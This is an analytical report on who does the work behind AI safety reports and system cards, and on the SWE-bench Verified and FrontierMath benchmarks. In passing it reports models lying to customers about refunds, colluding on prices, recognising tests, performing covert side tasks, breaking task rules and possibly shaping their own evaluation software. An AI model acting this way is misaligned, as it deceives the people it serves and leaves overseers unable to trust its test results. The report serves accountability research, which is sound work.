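# Attribution and accountability for work done by contractors and automated evaluators in AI safety reports

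## Who does the work behind an AI safety report

An AI safety report gives the results of an organisation's safety tests on an AI model. When the publisher also built the model, the report is usually called a "system card" or "model card". OpenAI described the card for its GPT-5.6 models as "a detailed report of the work we did" on the models' safety risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has chapters on training data, use of the models inside the company, biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement, and safeguards.

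The "we" in an AI safety report refers mostly to the developer's own staff. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes risk assessment as a job for internal teams, with outsiders confirming results, adding independence or supplying expertise. But outsiders do part of the work, and AI models now do as well.

Several audiences read these reports. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised under the policy it had in 2025 to share its results with the public (in summary), government bodies, its staff, its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board. Businesses also read the reports when deciding whether to adopt a model.

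The decision most closely tied to a safety report is the developer's choice of whether to release the model and with what safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Other decisions follow from tests that outsiders publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The country's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. People who act on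 such advice have usually never heard of the people who built the test.

### One test, eight steps

A safety test has several steps, and different people can do each one. Someone decides what harm to worry about (the threat model), writes the questions or tasks (the test items) and builds the software the model will act in (the environment). Someone runs the model, scores its outputs (grading) and reads the record of what it did (transcript review). Someone then judges what the scores mean (interpretation) and decides whether to ship the model (the release decision).

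Four kinds of participant share this work. Staff are employees of the organisation that signs the report. A contractor is a person or firm that the signer pays to carry out a step to the signer's specification. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that designs or runs a test and reaches its own findings, whether or not anyone pays it. An automated evaluator is software, usually an AI model, that runs, grades or reviews a test in place of a person. An automated evaluator used for scoring is called an automated grader.

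In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. One of its benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) was called Advanced Screening Evasion. Firms that synthesise DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous sequences, and the threat model is that an AI agent could help a customer get such a sequence past the software. An outside evaluator chose this threat, but more often the developer's staff do. The GPT-6.2 card, for example, has OpenAI's own section on biological and chemical threat modelling.

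**The test items** in this case also came from SecureBio. Items in a developer's own tests often draw on both in-house and outside work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI labels Bio-Probe an internal evaluation, but it is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI also hired software developers as contractors to screen the items of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

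**The environment** matters most when the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Building the environment can be the most laborious part of the test. AISI spent five months building the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. For the GPT-6.2 card, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, contributed a test in which the model had to carry out simulated laboratory work. Developers have also relied on environments run by the security firm Irregular, where incidents in 2026 showed how important the environment can be.

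**Running the model** requires deciding which version to test and how hard to push it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November. It tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, and SecureBio kept control of the method. An AI model can run the tests instead of a person. In 2025 Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to produce thousands of simulated interactions with OpenAI's models.

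**Grading** on Advanced Screening Evasion included counting refusals. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests when tested without OpenAI's biological classifiers, which are filters separate from the model that block dangerous exchanges. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request. Who does the grading varies widely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that scores AI companies on safety, recorded in 2025 that Google DeepMind had outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Pro using methods they chose themselves. Google DeepMind's own experts then rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports. Automated graders are common when there are thousands of outputs, and their mistakes can change a headline figure.

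**Transcript review** showed that in some cases in the SecureBio test, the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. A count of refusals would have missed this. Staff and outside evaluators both read transcripts, and they increasingly delegate this to AI models. The clearest admission comes from the investigation of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they rated well below human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother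 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes both remarks.

SecureBio and OpenAI both did some of the **interpretation** in the autumn test. SecureBio argued that help with a harmless sequence could transfer to a harmful one, and that refusals by the model itself matter because users might get round the classifiers. OpenAI compared the test results, along with its own, with the thresholds in its safety policy. Developers' staff usually make the final judgment, though outsiders sometimes check it. For example, SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and described this review as the first of its kind.

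**The release decision** belongs to the developer. After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The card describes this stage entirely in the first person plural. In the passages reproduced in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI writes "we determined" that the models meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. SecureBio's finding may have changed the model that the public got, but it did not give SecureBio a vote on the release.

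### Attribution, accountability and liability

Attribution is a statement of who carried out a step. Accountability is the duty to explain the step, correct its faults and bear the consequences. Liability is the part of accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. People confuse the three because, when one company does all the work, that company is also accountable and liable for it.

Attribution and accountability can fall on different parties. Suppose a statute requires a developer to file an accurate safety report. The developer pays a laboratory to run a biology test, and the laboratory publishes the score under its own name. A freelancer wrote the answer key for the laboratory, and several of the answers are wrong.

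- Attribution goes to the freelancer, who wrote the key.
- Accountability goes in the first place to the laboratory. It chose the freelancer, put its name to the score, and owes readers an explanation and a correction.
- Liability goes to the developer, because the statute puts the duty of accurate filing there and gives the regulator nobody else to fine.

The developer also has something to explain, since it picked the laboratory. But crediting the freelancer accurately would not settle who must fix the score or who pays. Attribution settles even less when software does the work. A report can attribute grading to an AI model, but nobody can fine the model or expect it to answer a regulator's letter, so a person or organisation has to be accountable for its work.

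Professional assurance has long distinguished between such roles. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside the audit of financial accounts, distinguishes between the party responsible for the thing under examination, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the engagement, and the practitioner who carries it out. BABL AI, which promotes the standard in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, is an audit consultancy that sells this kind of service, so it has a commercial interest in the standard, but the distinction is useful. The standard allows the responsible party and the measurer to be the same, as they are in most system cards.

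A company can also be sued over what its AI agents do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach, which agents carried out, was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What "external testing" can mean

Whether a firm is a contractor or an independent evaluator depends on the engagement, and one firm can be both in the same month. Gray Swan, a security company, runs private evaluations for AI developers. It also publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of how models behave on safety tests, which Gray Swan (2026) says it funds itself and controls editorially. However, it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models it tests. The results show no sign of favour. *Frontier Hazard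 Tracker* lists a Nemotron model as the easiest of 24 to break in a November 2026 red-teaming contest, where people try to break a model's safeguards. But "tested by Gray Swan" could mean either a confidential evaluation done to a client's order or a public test that the client could not stop.

Payment is a poor guide to whether an outside assessor worked as a contractor or as an independent evaluator. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. The contract excerpts at the end of that post are a better guide. They call the assessor "Supplier" and require OpenAI's written approval before the Supplier publishes. In its survey answers, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI added that it has the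 final say over what goes into its system cards. An evaluator can therefore be free to choose its methods but have much less control over what is published.

Terms also differ between engagements. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, did joint research with OpenAI before it became one of the company's assessors. In November 2026, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of Apollo's people would work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better than those in the 2025 excerpts, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally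 attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI announced three assessors besides Apollo, with very different jobs. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones objected to the word "independent" for the whole group because OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and in many cases approves the assessors' staff. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its objection is based on the published terms and seems fair to me, at least for Goodfire.

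OpenAI has changed what it counts as third-party evaluation. At a workshop in October 2024, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad divided the company's third-party evaluation into external red teaming, specialist assessments such as those by government AI safety institutes, and independent research, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A year later, OpenAI listed independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and structured probing by subject experts, and put red teaming and work with the government institutes in a separate list of other activities.

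Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's research staff, and added in the executive summary of the model's card, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." A reader cannot tell from this whether an outside group ran its own tests, reviewed Anthropic's, or gave an expert opinion after trying the model. The reader also cannot tell who the group was or whether it could have published a contrary finding. The body of a card may give some of these details, but practice varies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute could name nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, while Google DeepMind described its testers without naming them and xAI said only that it had commissioned some.

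A report should disclose who did each step, who specified the work, what software they used, and who could change the wording afterwards. According to a summary by UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency about the intent and method of a test, except for sensitive material such as biological datasets and jailbreak techniques. That exception protects the contents of dangerous tests, but it gives no obvious reason to withhold the name of the firm that wrote them.

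The other question is who should answer when a step goes wrong. Under sole responsibility, the signer answers for all the work, including that of its contractors and software, so it has a strong reason to check their work. Under divided responsibility, the report states which part another party answers for. Readers then know whom to ask, but a developer can use the division to shift blame to a small evaluator that had two weeks to work, limited access and no control over the final text.

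## The Claude Opus 4.6 system card read step by step

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card of more than 200 pages. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic more transparent than any other leading AI company. If this card leaves a step unattributed, other companies' cards probably do too.

According to the introduction, Anthropic ran every evaluation in-house except where the card mentions an external tester. This default covers only who ran the tests, so readers have to go through the later sections to find out who wrote the questions, graded the answers or read the transcripts.

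### Who evaluated, who criticised and who decided

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic assigned models to AI Safety Levels, and higher levels required stronger safeguards. It had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could stay at level 3 or had to move to level 4. According to section 1.2.3, the company's Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel teams tested the model and summarised their findings in a report. The Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed the report and wrote a critique. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO received both documents and made the decision.

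A reader who thinks the decision was wrong therefore knows which two officers made it. However, the section does not describe the Stress Testing team's criticism, so an outsider cannot tell whether the officers overruled any of it. Anthropic calls the review independent, although the reviewers are its own employees. The company also consulted "external experts" on the final results, but the section does not include their names or views. The changelog lists a later change to the wording of section 1.2.3, so Anthropic does seem to think it should keep this account accurate.

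Anthropic relied mostly on a staff survey to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed one threshold, the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so those tests could no longer do so. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the five who leaned towards yes had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this, and Anthropic contacted all five to clarify. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the card gives the headline result as 0 out of 16.

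Anthropic deserves credit for printing the original answers. But the card reports no similar follow-up with the eleven who said no, and following up with only one side can move the total in only one direction. The card also does not identify who contacted the five. If that person was a manager or had helped write the report, the respondents may have felt some pressure to agree.

### Crowd workers, contractors and expert trials

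The system card discusses crowd workers in one general paragraph, in section 1.1.3. Anthropic works with "data work platforms" to find people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The rest of the paragraph is about fair pay and safe working conditions. The paragraph does not name the platforms, give the number of workers or connect them to any particular test, so it does not show whether crowd workers wrote the attack prompts behind a given refusal rate.

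Anthropic is much more specific about the firms behind its biology tests. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long tasks about acquiring and designing viruses. SecureBio also supplied a multiple-choice virology test and a test of evading DNA screening. Faculty.ai helped build a set of computational biology tasks, and its specialists and Anthropic's staff analysed the outputs by hand. Deloitte designed a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, as well as the trial's marking scheme.

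The people in these trials are mostly anonymous. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs wrote research plans, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. The graders were "multiple expert graders", including former government personnel. More than a dozen specialists took part in a separate red-teaming exercise. There is good reason to keep these names private, since people who know how to make pathogens may not want that known publicly. That reason does not apply to details such as the number of graders, who paid them, or whether they had worked for Anthropic before.

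Anonymous advice also affected a threshold in Deloitte's trial, where graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of dangerous ability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after "further analysis and consultation with experts", which makes it easier to conclude that a model is safe. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, because the group using it averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds. If the group using a future model averages 3, the result will depend on which threshold applies, and readers will want to know who recommended the lower one.

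Attribution is weaker for other kinds of risk. Anthropic relies on partners for chemical weapons assessments but doesn't name them in the short section on chemical risks. In cybersecurity, it says unnamed "expert partners" helped develop its challenges. The descriptions of the five cyber categories with detailed results list 58 challenges, but the scores cover only 49. In one category, the description lists four challenges but the scores cover five. These differences are probably harmless, but the text beside the scores doesn't explain who dropped or added challenges, or why.

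### Outside findings, and whose words they are in

Anthropic printed AISI's findings in AISI's own words. AISI spent three working days testing whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instance of it. It also found that the model was better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Opus 4.6 correctly identified a test 45.5% of the time when shown a single interaction, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. AISI added that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. Anthropic then commented separately that the findings largely agreed with its internal analysis, so readers can compare the two.

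Apollo Research co-wrote its entry. It received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments and declined to give a formal assessment. The entry ends with a warning that the testing is not evidence for or against the model's alignment. If Anthropic had reported only that Apollo found no egregious misalignment, the statement would have been true but badly misleading.

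Anthropic paraphrases the findings of Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business as a test. Andon was mainly measuring the model's ability, but it noticed that Opus 4.6 was colluding on prices and lying to customers about refunds. Anthropic quotes the model's damaging reasoning about whether to withhold a $3.50 refund, and adds that the test's instructions were unusually direct in telling the model to maximise profit. The context is fair, but readers get both Andon's finding and Anthropic's defence from Anthropic.

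The system card omits some government findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing the model's biology skills, and the card describes what the Center looked for but gives no result. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude models for nuclear risk. To protect secrets, it gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish. So Anthropic signed a safety report that depends partly on results it could not examine in detail.

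Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and METR (2026) reviewed that report in a separate document. METR lists its evidence, which includes Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, and preliminary results from tests it had not released. Readers can therefore see how much of METR's judgment depended on Anthropic's material, which is hard to tell from a paragraph in a developer's system card.

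### Claude as a tester of Claude

Critics of the Opus 4.6 card focused on section 1.2.4.4. It describes how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own testing infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

That infrastructure is the software that gives the model its tasks, records what it does and calculates the score. A change to any of these can change a result. For example, if the software marks correct answers as wrong because of their formatting, the model scores lower on a dangerous task and looks safer until the bug is fixed. A model could therefore make itself look harmless by choosing which bugs to fix. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, and also warned that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand as deadlines tighten.

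Anthropic considered the risk small this time because it believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It said it was also monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an objection from Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the evaluating. In *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the complaint is that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. The circle runs like this: Anthropic trusts the test software because the model shows no sign of bad goals, and it knows that the model shows no sign of bad goals partly because of the tests.

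How serious this is depends on which tests Opus 4.6 helped to fix, and section 1.2.4.4 does not list them. Anthropic's alignment tests can still be relied on to assess the model if it fixed only the coding benchmarks, but not fully if it also worked on the alignment tests. Anthropic's belief about its training methods does not depend on tests of Opus 4.6 but presumably depends on tests of earlier models, and Claude models helped to run those tests too. The best outside evidence comes from AISI, because it used its own tasks. But AISI tested an early version for only three days, so its results are limited evidence, as its own caveats make clear.

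The argument would be easier to accept if Opus 4.6 were unable to hide any bad goals it had. In its sabotage report, Anthropic considers the model "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals". Yet the system card reports that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic did not think this undermined its conclusions. By September 2026 it had become less confident about its models in general, and in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

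Both of Anthropic's reasons are also about deliberate sabotage, but a model with no bad intentions can still misread a log or write a fix that breaks a grader. To judge this risk, it would help to know which tests the model changed and which employee approved each change. Software teams normally keep such records, so publishing a summary should not take much work.

AI checking can also catch mistakes. For its tests of AI research ability, Anthropic tried a Claude-based comparison of results across tests and models. The comparison showed grading failures and problems with submission formats, among other faults, and showed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of a code-optimisation task. Anthropic had already reported the same behaviour in Opus 4.5, but that time people had found it by reading the transcripts. The company argued that the faults did not change its overall picture,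 partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. The argument is reasonable when a fault affects only some runs, but a fault that affects every run would lower the best score too.

In the cross-posted version of the same post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi charges more broadly that most of the card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. This is close to true of the alignment chapter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated its own summaries for concerning behaviour. Opus 4.5 graded more than a hundred coding scenarios and powered a monitor that checked about 10% of Opus 4.6's activity in Claude Code within Anthropic. In the main behavioural audit, a Claude model played the user in about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6, and a Claude model also did the scoring. Anthropic's staff read hundreds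 or thousands of transcripts, out of the tens or hundreds of thousands that the tests generated.

The charge is wrong for biology, where Anthropic relied mainly on trials with human participants and on expert red-teamers because the model's scores on most of the automated tests were already too high to rule anything out.

Anthropic usually gives the exact version of the model that did a job, which is more detail than it gives about its human graders. But one chart caption lists the audit's scorer as a version of "Claude Opus 4", and another lists "Claude Opus 4.5". The first caption is probably missing a digit, but the two names refer to different models. In a comparison with other companies' models, Anthropic did more to avoid grading its own work by having Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 score the same conversations and reporting the average. Knowing which model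 did the grading does not tell readers how often it makes mistakes.

### AI models as reviewers of the card

For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 access to internal messages, most evaluation results and extensive information about training, and asked for an overall assessment of the new model. Opus 4.5 wrote that Opus 4.6 had made real progress on alignment but was too eager to finish tasks, and that its safeguards seemed weaker when it operated a computer than in conversation. Anthropic published this assessment, calling it "largely fair" and describing it as evidence "somewhat decoupled from our own judgment". It added that Claude does not yet have the research skills to be "trusted as an independent authority".

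Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review the alignment assessment. Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. It read a near-final draft of the alignment section and had access to relevant internal Slack discussions. Anthropic published the review in that section under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment". According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Mythos Preview commented on the time pressure behind the assessment, open questions about whether Opus 4.7 could tell when it was being tested, and thinner evidence from use inside the company. Anthropic broadly agreed with these comments and released Opus 4.7.

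These are useful comments. Human critics had made the point about time pressure when Opus 4.6 came out, and a reviewer that can read a long draft and the staff's messages in one sitting may notice things that a busy colleague misses. But the reviewer came from the company whose work it was reviewing. It probably shares some blind spots with the Claude models that did the testing, and it saw only what Anthropic gave it. Unlike METR, it could not publish its opinion elsewhere if Anthropic left the review out. If the review missed a serious fault, only Anthropic could be held responsible. The review is best read as an internal comment that Anthropic chose to publish.

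### How later cards compare

Anthropic's later cards are not always clearer. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card has almost the same sentence but doesn't name METR or anyone else. Both summaries give the outside finding in Anthropic's words. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic did name Gray Swan as the source of a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

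A paraphrase can also go out of date. Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems, contributed findings to the card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic later corrected its account of those findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report, and recorded the correction in a changelog. This is good practice, but it was possible because Eleos had a report to check against. When the developer's paraphrase is the only account of a test, readers can't notice such a mistake.

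OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 names Sequitur Research but refers to the academics behind Bio-Probe only by description. It uses "we determined" without identifying which officers judged the capability thresholds. SecureBio's separate report partly makes up for this by publicly explaining why the early version worried SecureBio.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of the outputs that outside testers got from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ratings matter because they determine whether an output counts as a finding. An outside biologist might think an answer gives real help to an attacker, while a company expert might rate it as minor because the same facts are in textbooks, and either could be right. Having one team rate everything has some merit, since different testers use different scales. But a reader who sees only the company's rating cannot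 know whether the testers disagreed with it, and cannot ask them because Google DeepMind did not name them. The company could solve most of this by publishing both ratings. The Institute's account is from 2025, and Google DeepMind may have changed its practice since.

In the comparison below, "named" means a reader can identify the organisation, team, office or model version that did the step. "Described" means the card gives only the kind of person or firm, or just "we". "Silent" means the card doesn't indicate who or what did the step.

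| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 card | Example from another card |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Described: Anthropic as a whole | GPT-6.2: described, as OpenAI's own work |
| Test items | Named for most biology tests; described for cyber ("expert partners") | GPT-6.2: described for Bio-Probe (seven academics) |
| Environment | Named: Opus 4.6 helped debug the test software. Silent in section 1.2.4.4 on who approved its fixes | GPT-6.2: named for the simulated laboratory test (Sequitur Research) |
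| Running the model | Named for outside tests, such as AISI's; otherwise Anthropic by default | Fable 5.1: named in the summary (METR). Opus 5.5: described in the summary ("external testing") |
| Grading and transcript review | Named for most AI graders; described for human experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro: described (Google DeepMind's own experts) |
| Crowd work on safety evaluation | Described in one general paragraph; silent there on the platforms and the tests | No example |
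| Interpretation | Named for internal teams; described for the outside experts consulted | Opus 4.7: named for the AI review of the alignment section (Mythos Preview) |
| Release decision | Named by office: Responsible Scaling Officer and CEO | GPT-6.2: described ("we determined") |

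## Test items made by contractors for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

The Opus 4.6 card names the firms that helped write its biology questions, but readers cannot check the questions, most of which are secret for good reason. Much more is public about SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Hired experts wrote or screened the items in both, and later audits found many of them faulty.

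### How 93 developers screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each problem starts from an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the issue text and the code, and writes a fix. The benchmark then runs tests from the programmer's original change, which the model never sees.

By 2024 OpenAI had noticed that some of these tests were unfair. In one problem, a model could pass only by issuing a warning in the exact words that programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company had 93 software developers with Python experience screen 1,699 problems. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. Three developers then labelled each problem separately, scoring from 0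 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a problem if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 that remained.

The choice of problems had a large effect on the score. With the same supporting software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench problems and 33.2% of the screened ones in SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise came from the screened set having a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose within each difficulty level.

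OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified partly for safety work. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, the score was one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy. In January 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3-mini listed the benchmark among its autonomy tests and rated the model Medium for autonomy, the first to get that rating. Later that year, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for AI research ability using the problems that OpenAI's developers had rated hardest. So the safety reports of two competing companies depended on the judgement of the same 93 people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also uses their work. It runs 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it has validated on its own systems, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

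### Why three labels missed the faults

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems (82 of 138) had serious faults. In 49 of them the tests required one particular way of writing the fix, in 26 the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention, and seven had miscellaneous faults.

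One of the 49 tasks was to improve how the tool pylint handles type hints. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. A correct fix that gave the function a different name would fail.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, so it overstates the fault rate in the whole set. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

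OpenAI does not explain why three labels per problem missed these faults, beyond saying that such tests are hard to get right. The procedure suggests some reasons. To spot a test that is too narrow, a developer has to imagine correct fixes that the test would reject. This is difficult in an unfamiliar codebase, and OpenAI did not require prior expertise in the codebases. The 2026 reviewers started with problems that a capable model had repeatedly failed, so they had good reason to suspect the tests. The scoring scale may also have let some faults through, because a problem stayed in if all three developers noticed a narrow test but scored it 1.

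Each problem had three labels, but how often each developer missed a fault may explain much of the rest. The screening removed about 1,160 problems, and the audit found 82 faulty ones among the problems that were kept, so between 6% and 7% of the known faults got through. Three people who each independently missed four faults in ten would together miss about that share. OpenAI thinks some of the removals were false alarms, and there may be more faults among the 362, so the developers' real miss rate was probably higher.

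The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. An AI judge rated how much each had memorised, and people reviewed the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks.

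In a safety assessment, tests that reject good fixes make a model look less able to work autonomously, and therefore safer, while memorised answers make it look more able. A reader can't tell from an old score which effect was larger.

OpenAI found the faults itself and deserves credit for publishing them, but it didn't repair the benchmark. It stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It didn't mention amending the earlier system cards that had cited the score. In June 2026, four months after the audit, the SWE-bench website still carried the claim that human annotators had reviewed each problem to ensure that "the test patches are correct". By then the advice to switch may also have needed checking, and OpenAI has since run a similar audit on SWE-bench Pro.

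The 2024 release handled attribution better than most. OpenAI published its labelling instructions and every label, so anyone could look up the scores for a given problem. It named 16 authors and thanked Tao Lin, who had first pointed out many of the faults. It thanked the developers only as "the many human annotators", without saying who employed them or what they were paid. Their names would not have told readers much. It would have been more useful for a safety report citing the score to say that the company being tested had chosen and trained the screeners, that they were not necessarily experts in the code, and that nobody had rechecked their work since 2024. Readers would still not have known that the tests were faulty, but they would have had less reason to take "human-validated" as a guarantee.

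### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems made with more than 60 mathematicians, and reports that no model could solve more than 2% of them. Epoch paid for the problems individually. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* brought the funding to wide attention. A commenter on the post who had read Epoch's job advertisements put the price at $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality.

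According to the post, Epoch made contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Many contributors believed that only Epoch would hold the answers. Epoch had not told them that OpenAI was paying for the work, and the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI either. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. A fifth version of the paper, published at about the same time, thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". OpenAI's access to the problems was not public.

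Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied to the post. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access. Epoch had told some but not all of the mathematicians that an AI lab was involved, and it had not named the lab.

A few days later, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising as a holdout set for independent testing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

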